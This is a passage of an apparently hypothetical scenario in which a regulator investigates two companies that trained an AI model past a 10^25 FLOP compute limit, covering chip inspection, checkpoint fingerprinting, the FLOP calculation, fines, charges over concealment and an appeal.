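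In mid-December a judge grants a warrant based on the technician's report, the electricity bills and the loan terms. Inspectors arrive the next morning. All 2,000 chips are there, and each passes an electronic test, so none is a dummy. An independent expert examines the saved models and job records on a secure computer, and reruns samples of the work. The medical fine-tuning is genuine, but it occupied the chips for only two weeks. For the next three months, the 1,400 chips continued a much larger run. That run's starting checkpoint matches the fingerprint Orrin filed.

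At 40 per cent of their top speed, 1,400 H100s would perform about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP in three months. Adding Orrin's earlier 7 × 10^24 gives 1.14 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 limit. Larkfield objects that the 40 per cent is only an estimate. The expert recalculates with 35 per cent, the lowest figure that fits the job records, and the total is still about 1.09 × 10^25. If the total had been below the limit, the regulator could have ordered the companies to stop before they reached it, but should not have fined them for exceeding it.

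The regulator fines both companies, takes custody of the model and moves the chips to a monitored facility. Criminal charges need more evidence, because Larkfield's founder says Orrin told her that the count restarted in September. Investigators find her message asking Orrin's research director how to keep the earlier total out of Larkfield's records, along with the director's reply. Prosecutors charge her and the director, but not the engineers, most of whom had seen a forged approval from the regulator and had no reason to doubt it.

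Orrin appeals against the finding that it controlled Larkfield, and a court hears the appeal within a month. Until the court rules, the order to stop training remains in force, but Orrin does not have to pay the fine. Meanwhile, the regulator gives each engineer it has cleared a letter saying so, since future employers may ask about the investigation.
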